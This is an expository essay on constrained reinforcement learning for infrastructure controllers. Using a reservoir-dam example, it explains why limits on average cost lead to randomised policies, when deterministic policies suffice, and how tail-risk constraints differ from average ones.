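# Deterministic policies and tail-risk limits for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

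## Learned controllers and the reservoir example

A learned controller is a control rule whose parameters are set by training, usually reinforcement learning, instead of by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, the rule acts, a number called the reward measures how good the result was, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions with higher rewards more likely. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) lists power systems and water supplies among the tasks that can be framed this way. Many learned controllers draw each action at random from a probability distribution instead of always taking the same action in a given situation. In a plant that can do permanent damage, this randomness is itself a safety concern.

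*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dam operator who regulates the gates at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream want water stored through winter and spring and released in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake's level to stay within a certain range, and hydropower, navigation and flood protection add competing demands. Suppose a controller balances all of these very well but leaves some chance that the gates open and the whole reservoir drains. Hayes and colleagues hold that nobody should consider such a policy, even if its other outcomes are optimal, because draining the reservoir would be catastrophic for the nearby town. They conclude that in such a case the controller should learn a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action for the same input.

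The conclusion applies only when the utility function (the formula that turns results on several objectives into one score) is known in advance and non-linear. If the formula is a plain weighted sum, the problem reduces to one with a single reward. Some deterministic policy then always reaches the best attainable value, so banning randomness does not reduce performance. If the formula is non-linear, for instance because the second metre of floodwater counts for far more than the first, a stochastic policy, which draws its action at random, can outperform every deterministic one, so the ban can reduce performance.

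Allowing the policy to be non-stationary, as Hayes and colleagues recommend, recovers part of that loss. Such a policy's action can depend on the date or on past results as well as on the present situation. In a small example from Roijers and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives 1 on each. Choosing between the first two actions by coin toss averages 1.5 on each objective, which beats the compromise. Strictly alternating between them also beats it, without any randomness, provided that rewards keep more than half their value with each step of delay.

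The argument in the draining case rests on the size of the harm. It takes up one paragraph of a long guide, and Hayes and colleagues do not test it when they later train deterministic policies on a simulated dam. Roijers and colleagues had earlier made a milder version of the argument, that it might be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by coin flip, but they saw no reason to rule out stochastic policies in most applications.

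### The dam as a decision problem

The state is whatever the controller needs to know about the plant, and in the simplest model of a dam it is one number, the volume of water in storage. The action is the volume to release over the next day, say. The disturbance is the part of the change that nobody chooses, here the inflow from rain and rivers. As long as the reservoir neither overflows nor runs dry, the water balance is

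$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w_t - a_t,$$

with storage $s$, inflow $w$ and release $a$ on day $t$. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, use a general equation of the same shape, with a random noise term where the inflow stands.

A policy maps the state to an action, written $a = \mu(s)$, or to a probability distribution over actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. An episode, or trajectory, is one run from start to finish, such as a year of daily releases. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight.

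Together, these pieces form a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For a real dam, storage alone does not satisfy this assumption, because a wet week makes another wet day more likely. A careful designer therefore adds recent inflow or snowpack to the state.

Choosing what to reward is harder. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual practice for a reservoir, which is to combine a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a negative reward for every step of unmet irrigation demand into one number. The engineer trains the controller, checks its behaviour and adjusts the penalties and rewards if it is unacceptable. They object that this process is half-blind and leaves the engineer to guess at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government,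 should decide.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the harm out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. A cost is a number that measures harm or violation, and a budget is the most of it that the constraint allows. In the form that Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use, with one constraint and in terms of reward, the problem is

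$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $b$ the budget. The constraint has priority. However much power a policy generates, it ranks below every policy that keeps to the budget if it breaks the budget itself.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the ways an episode could go, so a limit on it can permit rare but severe floods. Let the cost be 1 for each day of flooding downstream, ignore discounting, and set the budget at 2 days a year. A controller that floods the meadows for two days every spring meets this budget, and so does one that floods nothing for forty-nine years and then floods the town for a hundred days in the fiftieth. Stricter constraints include a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation; an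 almost-sure constraint, which must hold on every run that has positive probability; and a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which applies to the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes.

### Where the randomness comes from

"The controller acts at random" can describe several different things, and they call for different remedies.

Exploration is the most familiar source of randomness. A learner that always repeats its current best guess never finds out about the alternatives, so the training algorithm makes it try other actions. The crudest method occasionally picks one at random. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they try. In their example, a learner trying to hover a helicopter can crash constantly. A learner that explores at random also has to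 reach a disastrous state before it can identify that state as disastrous. For a dam, this is a strong reason to explore in a simulator.

For continuous actions such as a release, the usual method is to add noise. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, distinguish noise added to the action from noise added to the rule's parameters. Action noise changes each decision separately. If the rule sets a release of 50 cubic metres a second, the gates might deliver 47 today and 56 tomorrow. Parameter noise changes the rule once, at the start of an episode, and the altered rule runs without further noise until the episode ends.

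Many training algorithms also add an entropy bonus to the reward so that the learner does not settle on one action too early. The bonus is a multiple of the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across actions. It does not depend on the consequences of those actions, so a small chance of releasing slightly too much water can increase the bonus exactly as much as the same small chance of opening the gates completely.

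A third kind of randomness comes from mixture policies, which Roijers and colleagues describe. A mixture policy picks one of several deterministic policies with fixed probabilities. If a cautious rule for the dam stays below the flood budget and a bolder rule exceeds it, choosing between them with the right probabilities can meet the budget exactly. Unlike exploration noise, which is a training aid, this randomness is part of the solution, so removing it changes the solution.

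*Retriever*, a 2026 paper on robot software, treats a sampled action as a fixed function of the observation and some random bits, $a = f(z, \epsilon)$. Once a controller is in service, engineers can stop supplying fresh bits or leave the sampling on. They can also draw the bits from a seeded generator and keep the seed, which lets an investigator reproduce the run afterwards. Keeping the seed helps with tracing a fault but does not reduce the risk to the town.

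If sampling is left on, the draining argument applies literally to Gaussian policies, a very common design. A Gaussian policy adds bell-shaped noise to the release, so every release has some probability, including the largest that the gates can physically deliver. If the chance of a ruinous draw is 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 31 per cent. If decisions are hourly and each carries the same risk, it is above 99.9 per cent. The exception is a policy that can draw only from a set of safe actions. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) builds that restriction into the policy. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant, can also enforce it.

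The last source of randomness is the environment, including rain, faulty sensors and the timing of events. García and Fernández note that because of it, even an optimal policy can perform poorly on some runs. A deterministic policy in service has no exploration noise, no added spread from an entropy bonus, no coin flips and no live sampling, but it is still exposed to randomness in the environment. Rozada and colleagues train a deterministic policy directly, with no noise in its actions, so all the variety in training has to come from the environment. Montenegro and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that some environments vary too little for that to work.

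Researchers disagree about how much randomness to remove from learned controllers. Rozada and colleagues write that random actions are often prohibitive in safety-critical domains, and Montenegro and colleagues (2024) say that stochastic controllers typically miss the standards of reliability, safety and traceability that industrial plants require. Both groups offer these claims as motivation, not as experimental findings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, counts safety-sensitive exploration among the areas where stochastic policies remain central, on the grounds that they represent uncertainty and allow controlled sampling. The two positions are compatible if the first concerns a plant in service and the second a learner still in training.

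### When one action matters

Most random draws are harmless, even when the controller operates a dam. If it releases 3 per cent more water than planned, it can correct the error by releasing less the next day. Draining the reservoir differs in three ways, each of which can occur without the others.

Draining the reservoir does irreversible harm to the town. García and Fernández call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state back to any other. They observe that many risky domains are not ergodic, since a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own. They also cite work by Ryabko and Hutter on recoverable environments, in which the optimal policy is still achievable after early mistakes. The simple dam model is misleading because its only state is the volume of water, which a few wet months can restore, and it omits the town. Unless the designer represents the damage to the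 town as a cost or as an extra state that the plant can never leave, the training algorithm will treat a catastrophe as a temporary water shortage.

Permanent damage also varies in how quickly it happens. A slightly high release that wears away a river bank over months gives the controller time to detect the erosion and reduce the flow. But if the controller opens the gates fully, the water is already in the valley by the next decision, and no later action can bring it back.

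There is also only one dam, which matters when choosing how to score a policy. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this with a utility function $u$ and a vector of results $\mathbf{R}$. The first applies the function to the average result, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}])$, and suits a user who runs the policy many times and cares about the long-run balance. The second averages the utility of single runs, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$, and suits a user who gets one run, like a patient choosing a treatment. They give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts by itself.

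The two methods can give very different utilities for the same policy. Suppose a policy always delivers full irrigation, worth 1, and keeps the town safe in 99 runs out of 100. The utility equals the irrigation score if the safety score is at least 0.9, and −1,000 otherwise. The average safety score is 0.99, so the first method gives the policy a utility of 1, the best possible. The second gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −9. The second method better reflects the situation of people who live below a dam, because a good average over many hypothetical reservoirs doesn't protect them if their own fails.

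A household thermostat has none of these features, even if it decides at random each minute whether to run the heating, with odds that depend on the room temperature. A bad draw changes the temperature by a fraction of a degree. The odds shift after the next reading, and the room returns to the right temperature within minutes. The thermostat makes many thousands of draws over a winter, and the household cares about the average result. A deterministic policy might save some wear on the boiler, but it would not be a safety measure.

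So a case for determinism has to rest on the plant as well as the policy, and even for the dam it conflates two concerns, random actions and constraints that hold only on average. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) begins with a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. A deterministic policy prevents the random lane changes, but a car that follows a fixed rule can still run out of fuel if its fuel budget holds only on average. McMahan therefore asks for deterministic policies for predictability and stricter constraints for trustworthiness.

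For the dam, too, whether the policy must be deterministic is a separate question from whether determinism is enough. An alternative might be to keep choosing releases at random but exclude the dangerous ones. A deterministic policy might still be unsafe, because a fixed rule can open the gates every time a certain reading comes in.

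## How a limit on average cost leads to random policies

When a constrained Markov decision process limits average cost, the best policy often has to choose some actions at random, even if nobody added noise to the controller. An example of a dam with two release rules shows why.

Each month the operator follows one of the two rules. The cautious rule earns 60 and never drains the reservoir. Full opening earns 100 and drains it, at a cost of 1. Suppose, unrealistically, that the reservoir refills before the next month, so the months are independent. The average cost must stay within a budget of 0.01 a month.

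If the operator opens fully with probability $p$, the average cost is $p$ and the average income is $60 + 40p$. The budget caps $p$ at 1 per cent, so the optimal policy sets $p$ to 1 per cent and earns 60.4. A deterministic rule that treats every month alike must either never open fully, which earns 60, or always open fully, which earns 100 but exceeds the budget a hundredfold. Randomising therefore adds 0.4 a month to the best income such a rule can earn within the budget, and an algorithm that solves the problem correctly will choose the random policy.

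Replacing the budget with a fine for each draining gives a different answer. If the fine is below 40, the best policy is to open fully every month, and if it is above 40, the best policy is never to open fully. At exactly 40 the two policies are equally good, and 1 per cent is no better than any other frequency. This value of 40 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost at which the expected fines equal the extra income from opening fully.

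Water engineers have used such fines since at least the 1970s. *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint* (Askew, 1974) showed that policies which maximise a water system's expected net benefit can carry significant probabilities of failure. Askew charged a fixed fine for every failure and used simulation to estimate how often the resulting policy failed. In a model with many storage levels and seasons, raising the fine should change the policy in many small steps instead of one jump, so the engineer can get close to the limit without any random draws.

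### The linear program

In a model with many states, the release in one month affects which states come up later, so the operator can't choose the odds for each state separately. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a textbook that first appeared in 1999, covers the standard way round this, which is to solve for frequencies instead of solving for the policy directly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time steps in which the plant is in state $s$ and the controller takes action $a$. With $K$ cost limits, the problem becomes

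$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le b_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. The first constraint requires the plant to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The next makes the shares add up to 1, and the last keeps each average cost $c_k$ within its budget $b_k$. Every line is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

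To turn the answer back into a policy, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) divides each frequency by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the plant never visits that state and the choice of action there makes no difference.

The number of random choices follows from counting constraints. The frequencies that satisfy all the constraints form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always has a maximum at one of its corners. At a corner, the number of positive frequencies is at most the number of independent constraints. With $|S|$ states there are $|S|$ balance equations, but one of them follows from the others. The condition that the frequencies add up to 1 brings the number of independent equations back to $|S|$, and the $K$ cost limits bring the total to $|S|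 + K$.

So at most $|S| + K$ frequencies are positive. Each state that the plant visits has at least one positive frequency, for the action taken there, so at most $K$ are extra. (A state that the plant never visits has none, but its balance equation drops out too.) Each state in which the controller chooses at random between actions has at least one extra, so there can be at most $K$ such states. With no cost limits there are none, which agrees with the classical result that an ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. The two-rule dam has one state and one limit, and its two positive frequencies are 0.99 and 0.01.

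Ross (1989) proved this bound for long-run averages in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. *Ergodic Control of Markov Chains with Constraints* (1994) extended it to models with countably infinite states. For discounted rewards, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that some optimal policy needs at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one.

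Ross's proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the model is unichain, meaning that under any fixed deterministic rule there is only one set of states in which the plant can settle permanently, wherever it starts. Irreversible damage violates the unichain condition. If the dam model includes a "town destroyed" state that the plant can never leave, there are two such sets under the cautious rule, because a plant that starts with the town intact stays that way forever, and so does one that starts with the town destroyed. The discounted version of the program does not need the unichain condition, but it does need a fixed probability distribution over starting states, and the best policy can change with that distribution. Without cost limits, as Roijers and colleagues note, one policy is optimal from every start.

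According to *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1996), when a model is not unichain, a limit on expected frequencies may also leave a single optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal whatever has happened so far. The limit applies to the average over all possible runs, so low costs in runs that settle somewhere safe can offset high costs in runs that settle somewhere dangerous. An operator whose system has already settled somewhere dangerous does not benefit from the safe runs that could have happened instead.

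### Two ways to spend the same budget

The operator of the two-rule dam can follow the optimum by choosing a rule at random every month, with a 1 per cent chance of full opening. Another way, called a mixture policy, is to choose a rule at random once, at the start, and follow it for ten years. The operator then has a 99 per cent chance of following the cautious rule for all ten years and a 1 per cent chance of opening the dam fully every month.

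Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008), prove that in a finite discounted problem, any policy with at most $K$ extra actions has an equivalent mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. These policies can form a sequence in which each differs from the next in only one state. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a tighter bound in a model where the plant can get from any state to any other. The bound counts only the limits that bind at the optimum, so a plant with five cost limits, of which one binds, needs a mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

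"Equivalent" here means that the frequencies match, and so do the averages of every reward and cost that depends on the state and action. The runs themselves can still differ. The comparison below shows the two ways of drawing over 120 months, alongside the cautious rule and a fixed timetable.

| Policy over ten years | Average income a month | Average number of drainings | Chance of at least one draining |
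|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Draw every month | 60.4 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Draw once, at the start | 60.4 | 1.2 | 1% |
| Open fully every hundredth month | 60.33 | 1 | 100% |

The 70 per cent is $1 - 0.99^{120}$. The single draw has the same average because its rare bad outcome is 120 drainings in a row. If the first draining would destroy the town, the other 119 would add little harm, so almost anyone living there would prefer the single draw to the monthly one, even though the average does not distinguish them.

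Feinberg and Shwartz also found optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation during any run, whereas an ordinary stochastic policy may keep making random draws for ever. They call this limit a "pleasing aesthetic property". For the dam it also affects safety, because each extra draw is another chance of flooding the town.

Ross proved that, for problems with a single limit, a round-robin policy, which takes turns between actions without any random draw, is also optimal for the long-run average. The timetable in the last row is such a policy. Its income in the table is slightly below 60.4 because ten years is not a whole number of hundred-month cycles. In this example, it always opens the dam fully in month 100. Although it is completely predictable and meets the budget, it is the worst of the four policies for avoiding a disaster during the decade.

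Applying the limit to each run separately doesn't necessarily help. *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes* recommends such sample-path constraints because they avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle. For the dam, suppose that in every run the long-run share of months with a draining must be at most 0.01. This limit rules out the single draw, even though its risk is only 1 per cent, because one run in a hundred would drain the dam every month. It allows the monthly draw, despite the 70 per cent risk, because the share settles at 0.01 in practically every run.

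### Utility of the average and average utility

Hayes and colleagues use the term scalarised expected returns (SER) for the utility of the average result, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}])$, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) for the average utility of single runs, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$. A constrained problem with limits on averages belongs with SER, since rewards and costs enter it only as averages.

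Suppose a decade is worth its total income, minus 10,000 if the dam drains at least once. Under ESR, the cautious policy scores 7,200. The policy that makes one random draw earns 7,248 on average but has a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000, so it scores 7,148. The policy that makes a random draw every month earns the same average income but has about a 70 per cent chance of losing 10,000, so it scores roughly 240. Under SER, the two random policies score the same under any utility function, because their average income and average number of drainings are identical.

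Drawing once is better than permanent caution if losing the town costs less than 4,800. Drawing every month is better only if the loss costs less than about 69, which is little more than one month's income. ESR is the right criterion for a single dam, because the dam gets only one run.

ESR is harder to compute with. Most planning and learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which for an ordinary Markov decision process defines the best achievable value of a state as

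$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

The equation splits the future into the next reward and everything after it, which works only if the value of a whole run is the sum of the values of its steps. Roijers and colleagues give a small example in which it isn't. Their utility function scores results by how far they fall short of an ideal, here 3 on each of two objectives. One step yields 0 and 3, and the next yields 3 and 0. The summed rewards reach the ideal and score 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03.

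The dam has the same problem. In month 80, the harm from opening the gates depends on whether the dam has already drained. If it has, the 10,000 is lost and opening the gates fully earns 40 more. If it hasn't, the 10,000 could still be lost. The amount of water in storage doesn't show whether the dam has drained before, so a controller that sees only storage can't choose correctly. The designer has to add that history to the state. One yes-or-no entry is enough here, but a utility function that depends on total income needs a running total. Roijers and colleagues warn that such additions can make the state space too large to handle.

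*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) also points out that the usual Bellman optimality equations fail once there is a constraint, so a planner can't work backwards from the last step. McMahan explains that the value of a decision may depend on costs from earlier decisions and from decisions in other states. The linear program avoids this problem by solving for all states together, which works because average rewards and costs depend only on the frequencies. The utility of single runs depends on more than the frequencies, as the two ways of drawing show, so under ESR the program works only after the designer has added the missing history to the state.

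### The case for average limits

The practical argument for average limits is that people can solve the resulting problems. McMahan notes that linear programming finds the best stochastic policy in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best deterministic policy under the same limit is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The frequencies are also useful when the controller has to learn the transition probabilities from data. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the linear program to derive its results on how much data a learner needs, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the long-run version above as its benchmark.

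The size of the problem limits this advantage. One reservoir with 100 storage levels, 12 months and 20 possible releases gives 24,000 unknowns, which is easy to solve. Ten linked reservoirs with 100 levels each have $10^{20}$ combinations of storage, before counting the month or the releases. Hayes and colleagues observe that water levels are continuous, so the number of states is infinite and designers have to approximate. In such cases the linear program shows what the best policy looks like, but a trained controller only approximates that policy.

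A limit on the average also suits harms that build up gradually. For example, each start of the motor that moves a dam's gates might cause a little wear. If the motor averages 10 starts a day, with a standard deviation of 3 and no correlation between days, the expected total over ten years is 36,500 starts, with a standard deviation of about 180, or half a per cent. An engineer who controls the average therefore practically controls the total. By contrast, the monthly draw leads to an average of 1.2 drainings per decade, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the number in any one decade can be far from the average. Energy use resembles motor wear, because the annual bill is a sum of many small amounts and a low reading tomorrow can offset a high one today.

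Averaging suits wear slightly less well than energy. Hayes and colleagues describe wind turbines, where higher power output puts more stress on the components and shortens their lives. Operators often combine power and stress in a weighted sum, but Hayes and colleagues expect the true relation between control actions and maintenance costs to be complex. Breakage should not be averaged, because a part that tolerates a thousand small loads may still break under one large one.

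A limit on average cost gives some protection even against catastrophes. If a cost is never negative, the chance that it reaches some level $c$ in a run is at most its average divided by $c$ (Markov's inequality). If the limit is an average of two flood days a year, for example, the chance of a hundred-day flood is at most 2 per cent a year. That risk is still too high for a town that couldn't survive such a flood, but the designer can use the bound to choose the limit. If the limit is zero, the bound is also zero, and the average limit becomes an almost-sure constraint.

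Much of the trouble with the two-rule dam therefore comes from setting the budget at 0.01 expected drainings a month, which allows 1.2 in a decade. If the designer allows 0.01 for the whole decade, the chance of any draining is at most 1 per cent, whether the operator draws every month or only once. This tighter budget eliminates nearly all of the 0.4 a month that the random draw had earned.

The designer could instead add the "town destroyed" state and count a cost only for the first draining. The average cost over the decade is then the probability of losing the town, so the average limit becomes a chance constraint. The designer must also remove the reward for water released after the disaster. Otherwise, once the town is gone, the best policy is to open the gates fully every month, because further drainings add no cost.

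## When a deterministic policy loses nothing, and what it fails to prevent

In the two-rule dam, the operator loses 0.4 a month if random draws are banned. In many other problems the operator loses nothing, because some deterministic policy does as well as the best random one. That deterministic policy can also have the same rate of disasters as the random one.

A deterministic policy loses nothing in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a discounted sum of rewards and no cost limits. Suppose that in some state the controller opens the gates with probability 30 per cent and otherwise keeps them shut. The value of the state is then a weighted average of the values of the two actions, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Always taking the better action is therefore at least as good, and the same holds in every other state. This argument no longer holds under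 a cost limit, because the action with the higher reward may also have the higher cost.

*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) describes the difference geometrically. Each policy is a point, with its average cost on one axis and its average reward on the other. In a finite discounted problem, the policies fill the convex hull of the deterministic ones, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched round those points. If reward is the only axis, the hull is a line segment with a deterministic policy at each end, so the best policy can be deterministic. With a cost axis as well, the budget cuts across the hull, and the best point within the budget may lie between two corners. For the two-rule dam, the corners are the cautious rule at (0, 60) and full opening at (1, 100). The budget line at 0.01 crosses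 the segment between them at a reward of 60.4, where there is no deterministic policy.

### States without atoms

If the state varies continuously, deterministic policies can fill the gaps between the corners. Feinberg and Piunovskiy call a Markov decision process atomless if no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action:

$$\mu(x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid x, a) = 0 \quad \text{for all states } x, y \text{ and every permitted action } a.$$

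Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. River inflow, for example, has zero chance of equaling one exact number tomorrow but a positive chance of falling within a range.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that in an atomless discounted problem, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with exactly the same average for every reward and cost. The counterpart depends only on the present state. The theorem requires finitely many rewards and costs, all bounded, and a fixed distribution of starting states. It also covers a class of undiscounted problems in which every policy ends the process soon enough on average. It does not cover long-run averages.

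The proof uses the state as a source of randomness. Given two deterministic policies, the controller follows the first when the state lies in some region and the second everywhere else. As the region grows from nothing to the whole state space, the averages move from those of the second policy to those of the first. They change continuously because no single state has positive probability. With one reward, this gives every value in between. Feinberg and Piunovskiy then extend the result to several rewards and costs by induction on their number.

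### The inflow band

Suppose the operator of the two-rule dam sees each month's inflow before choosing a rule. The inflow is equally likely to take any value between 50 and 150 million cubic metres, and the months are independent. The operator always opens fully if the inflow is between 80 and 81 million and is always cautious otherwise.

This deterministic rule opens the gates fully in 1 per cent of months. It earns 60.4 a month on average, uses the whole budget of 0.01, and has a 70 per cent chance of draining the dam at least once in ten years. All of these figures are the same for the policy that makes a random draw every month, so removing the draw does not make disasters less frequent.

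A deterministic policy does help with inspection. An engineer who reads the rule can find the band, ask what it is for and delete it. An investigator who replays the same inflows will see the same gate movements. Such a band might be much harder to find in a neural network with dozens of inputs.

A deterministic counterpart can be more dangerous than the random policy it replaces. The band rule has the same averages as the policy that draws once, at the start of the decade, so it counts as that policy's counterpart too. Replacing the single draw with the band rule raises the chance of losing the town from 1 per cent to 70 per cent.

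A deterministic policy can keep the risk at 1 per cent if the state records the first month's inflow. It could open fully every month if the first inflow fell in the band, and never open fully otherwise. The limit on average cost allows both this policy and the band rule.

Making drainings less frequent therefore requires changing the constraint. For example, if the limit is 0.01 expected drainings over the whole decade, the band must shrink from a million cubic metres to about 8,300.

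The distribution of states at a real dam is not perfectly atomless. When a reservoir is full, excess water spills, so storage sits at exactly its maximum with positive probability. Including the inflow in the state removes this atom, unless the river sometimes runs completely dry. Digital gauges also have only finitely many possible readings. If a gauge had 50 equally likely readings, each would have a probability of 2 per cent, and no fixed rule based on one month's reading could open the gates 1 per cent of the time. The size of the problem depends on how finely the controller can distinguish one situation from another, and with 10,000 readings it would practically disappear.

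### Replacing the budget with a fine

Rozada and colleagues use the atomless result to justify training deterministic policies with a Lagrange multiplier. They prove that the duality gap is zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions, where the actions, rewards and costs are all bounded. They assume that the problem is atomless and that some deterministic policy satisfies the constraint with some margin.

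The two-rule dam illustrates the duality gap. Instead of facing a fixed budget, the operator could pay a fine of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above it and receive a rebate at the same rate for each unit below it. The cautious rule then nets $60 + 0.01\lambda$ a month, and full opening nets $100 - 0.99\lambda$. For any fine, the larger of these is an upper bound on what a policy can earn within the budget, because such a policy never pays a net fine. The lowest upper bound is 60.4, at $\lambda = 40$. If the operator can't see the inflow, the best deterministic rule within the budget earns only 60, and the 0.4 shortfall from the bound is the duality gap. The band rule closes the gap by earning 60.4, but the operator must be able to see the inflow to use it.

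When the gap is zero, the optimal fine gives the best value achievable within the budget, but it doesn't identify the policy that achieves it. At a fine of 40, the cautious rule, full opening and every band in between net 60.4, but only a band of exactly 1 per cent earns 60.4 within the budget. Rozada and colleagues point out that, in general, the policies that do best under the optimal fine need not solve the constrained problem. Their training algorithm therefore searches for the policy and the fine together, with extra terms that make the search more stable.

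Rozada and colleagues give the example of a linear system in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. The controller incurs quadratic penalties for large deviations and large actions. The noise makes every transition atomless, though the starting state must also have a continuous distribution. They call the atomless condition mild because random disturbances are common in physical systems. Their example also assumes bounded states, which Gaussian noise alone does not guarantee. Capping the state at a maximum, as a spillway does, can reintroduce atoms.

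### All-or-nothing choices in finite problems

In a model with finitely many states, finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on average cost is NP-hard, a result McMahan credits to Feinberg (2000). The difficulty resembles that of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose whole items to fit a weight limit.

Suppose the operator may make one bold release in each of three months, with a limit of 5 expected hours of flooding in total. The March release gains 7 and adds 3 expected hours of flooding. The April and May releases each gain 5 and add 2.5 hours. The best random policy makes the March release for certain and the April release with probability 80 per cent, for an average gain of 11. A deterministic policy can't make both of these releases, because together they would add 5.5 hours. Its best choice is to skip March, although March offers the most gain per hour of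 flooding, and release in April and May for a gain of 10. Rounding the random policy down to the March release alone would gain only 7. The number of combinations to check grows from eight with three monthly decisions to about $10^{110}$ with a decision on each of 365 days.

McMahan proposes an approximation scheme. The user chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the algorithm returns a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and earns at most $\epsilon$ less than the best deterministic policy that does so. If no deterministic policy fits the budget, the algorithm reports that. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with $1/\epsilon$.

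The scheme first minimises cost subject to an income target, instead of maximising income within a cost budget. Later steps round numbers to save time, and the rounding errors then reduce income without pushing cost over the budget.

To meet the target, McMahan adds a value demand $v$ to the state, which is the average income that the controller must still earn from that point on. When the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, it also sets a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$, and together these must satisfy

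$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v.$$

Suppose the two-rule dam has two months left and must earn 140, and the second month is equally likely to be wet or dry. The cautious rule earns 60 now, so the remaining demands must average at least 80. The controller might set the demand at 100 if the second month starts wet and 60 if it starts dry. It would then open fully only in the wet case, so the expected number of drainings would be 0.5. Opening fully now would raise that number to at least 1.

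Ordinary planning failed because the right choice in one state depends on costs in others. When each state has its own demand, the planner can find the lowest-cost way to meet it without considering the other states, and can work backwards from the last month.

The hard part is now choosing the demands. With 100 possible next states and 1,000 possible demands for each, there are $1{,}000^{100}$ combinations. McMahan's second idea is to go through the next states one at a time, tracking only the expected income from the demands chosen so far. If two partial lists provide the same income, the planner keeps the cheaper one, because the remaining choices are the same for both. The standard method for the knapsack problem does the same. McMahan calls this approximate dynamic programming over the action space, because the list of demands is part of the action.

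Even so, the number of different demands and partial sums can grow exponentially, so the last step rounds them down to a grid. With $H$ time steps and $S$ states, the spacing of the grid is

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{H(S+1)+1}.$$

The rounding must be fine because errors build up over time and across the list of next states. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, so the minimum cost of the rounded problem is no higher than that of the original. The planner then looks for the largest starting demand whose minimum cost fits the budget.

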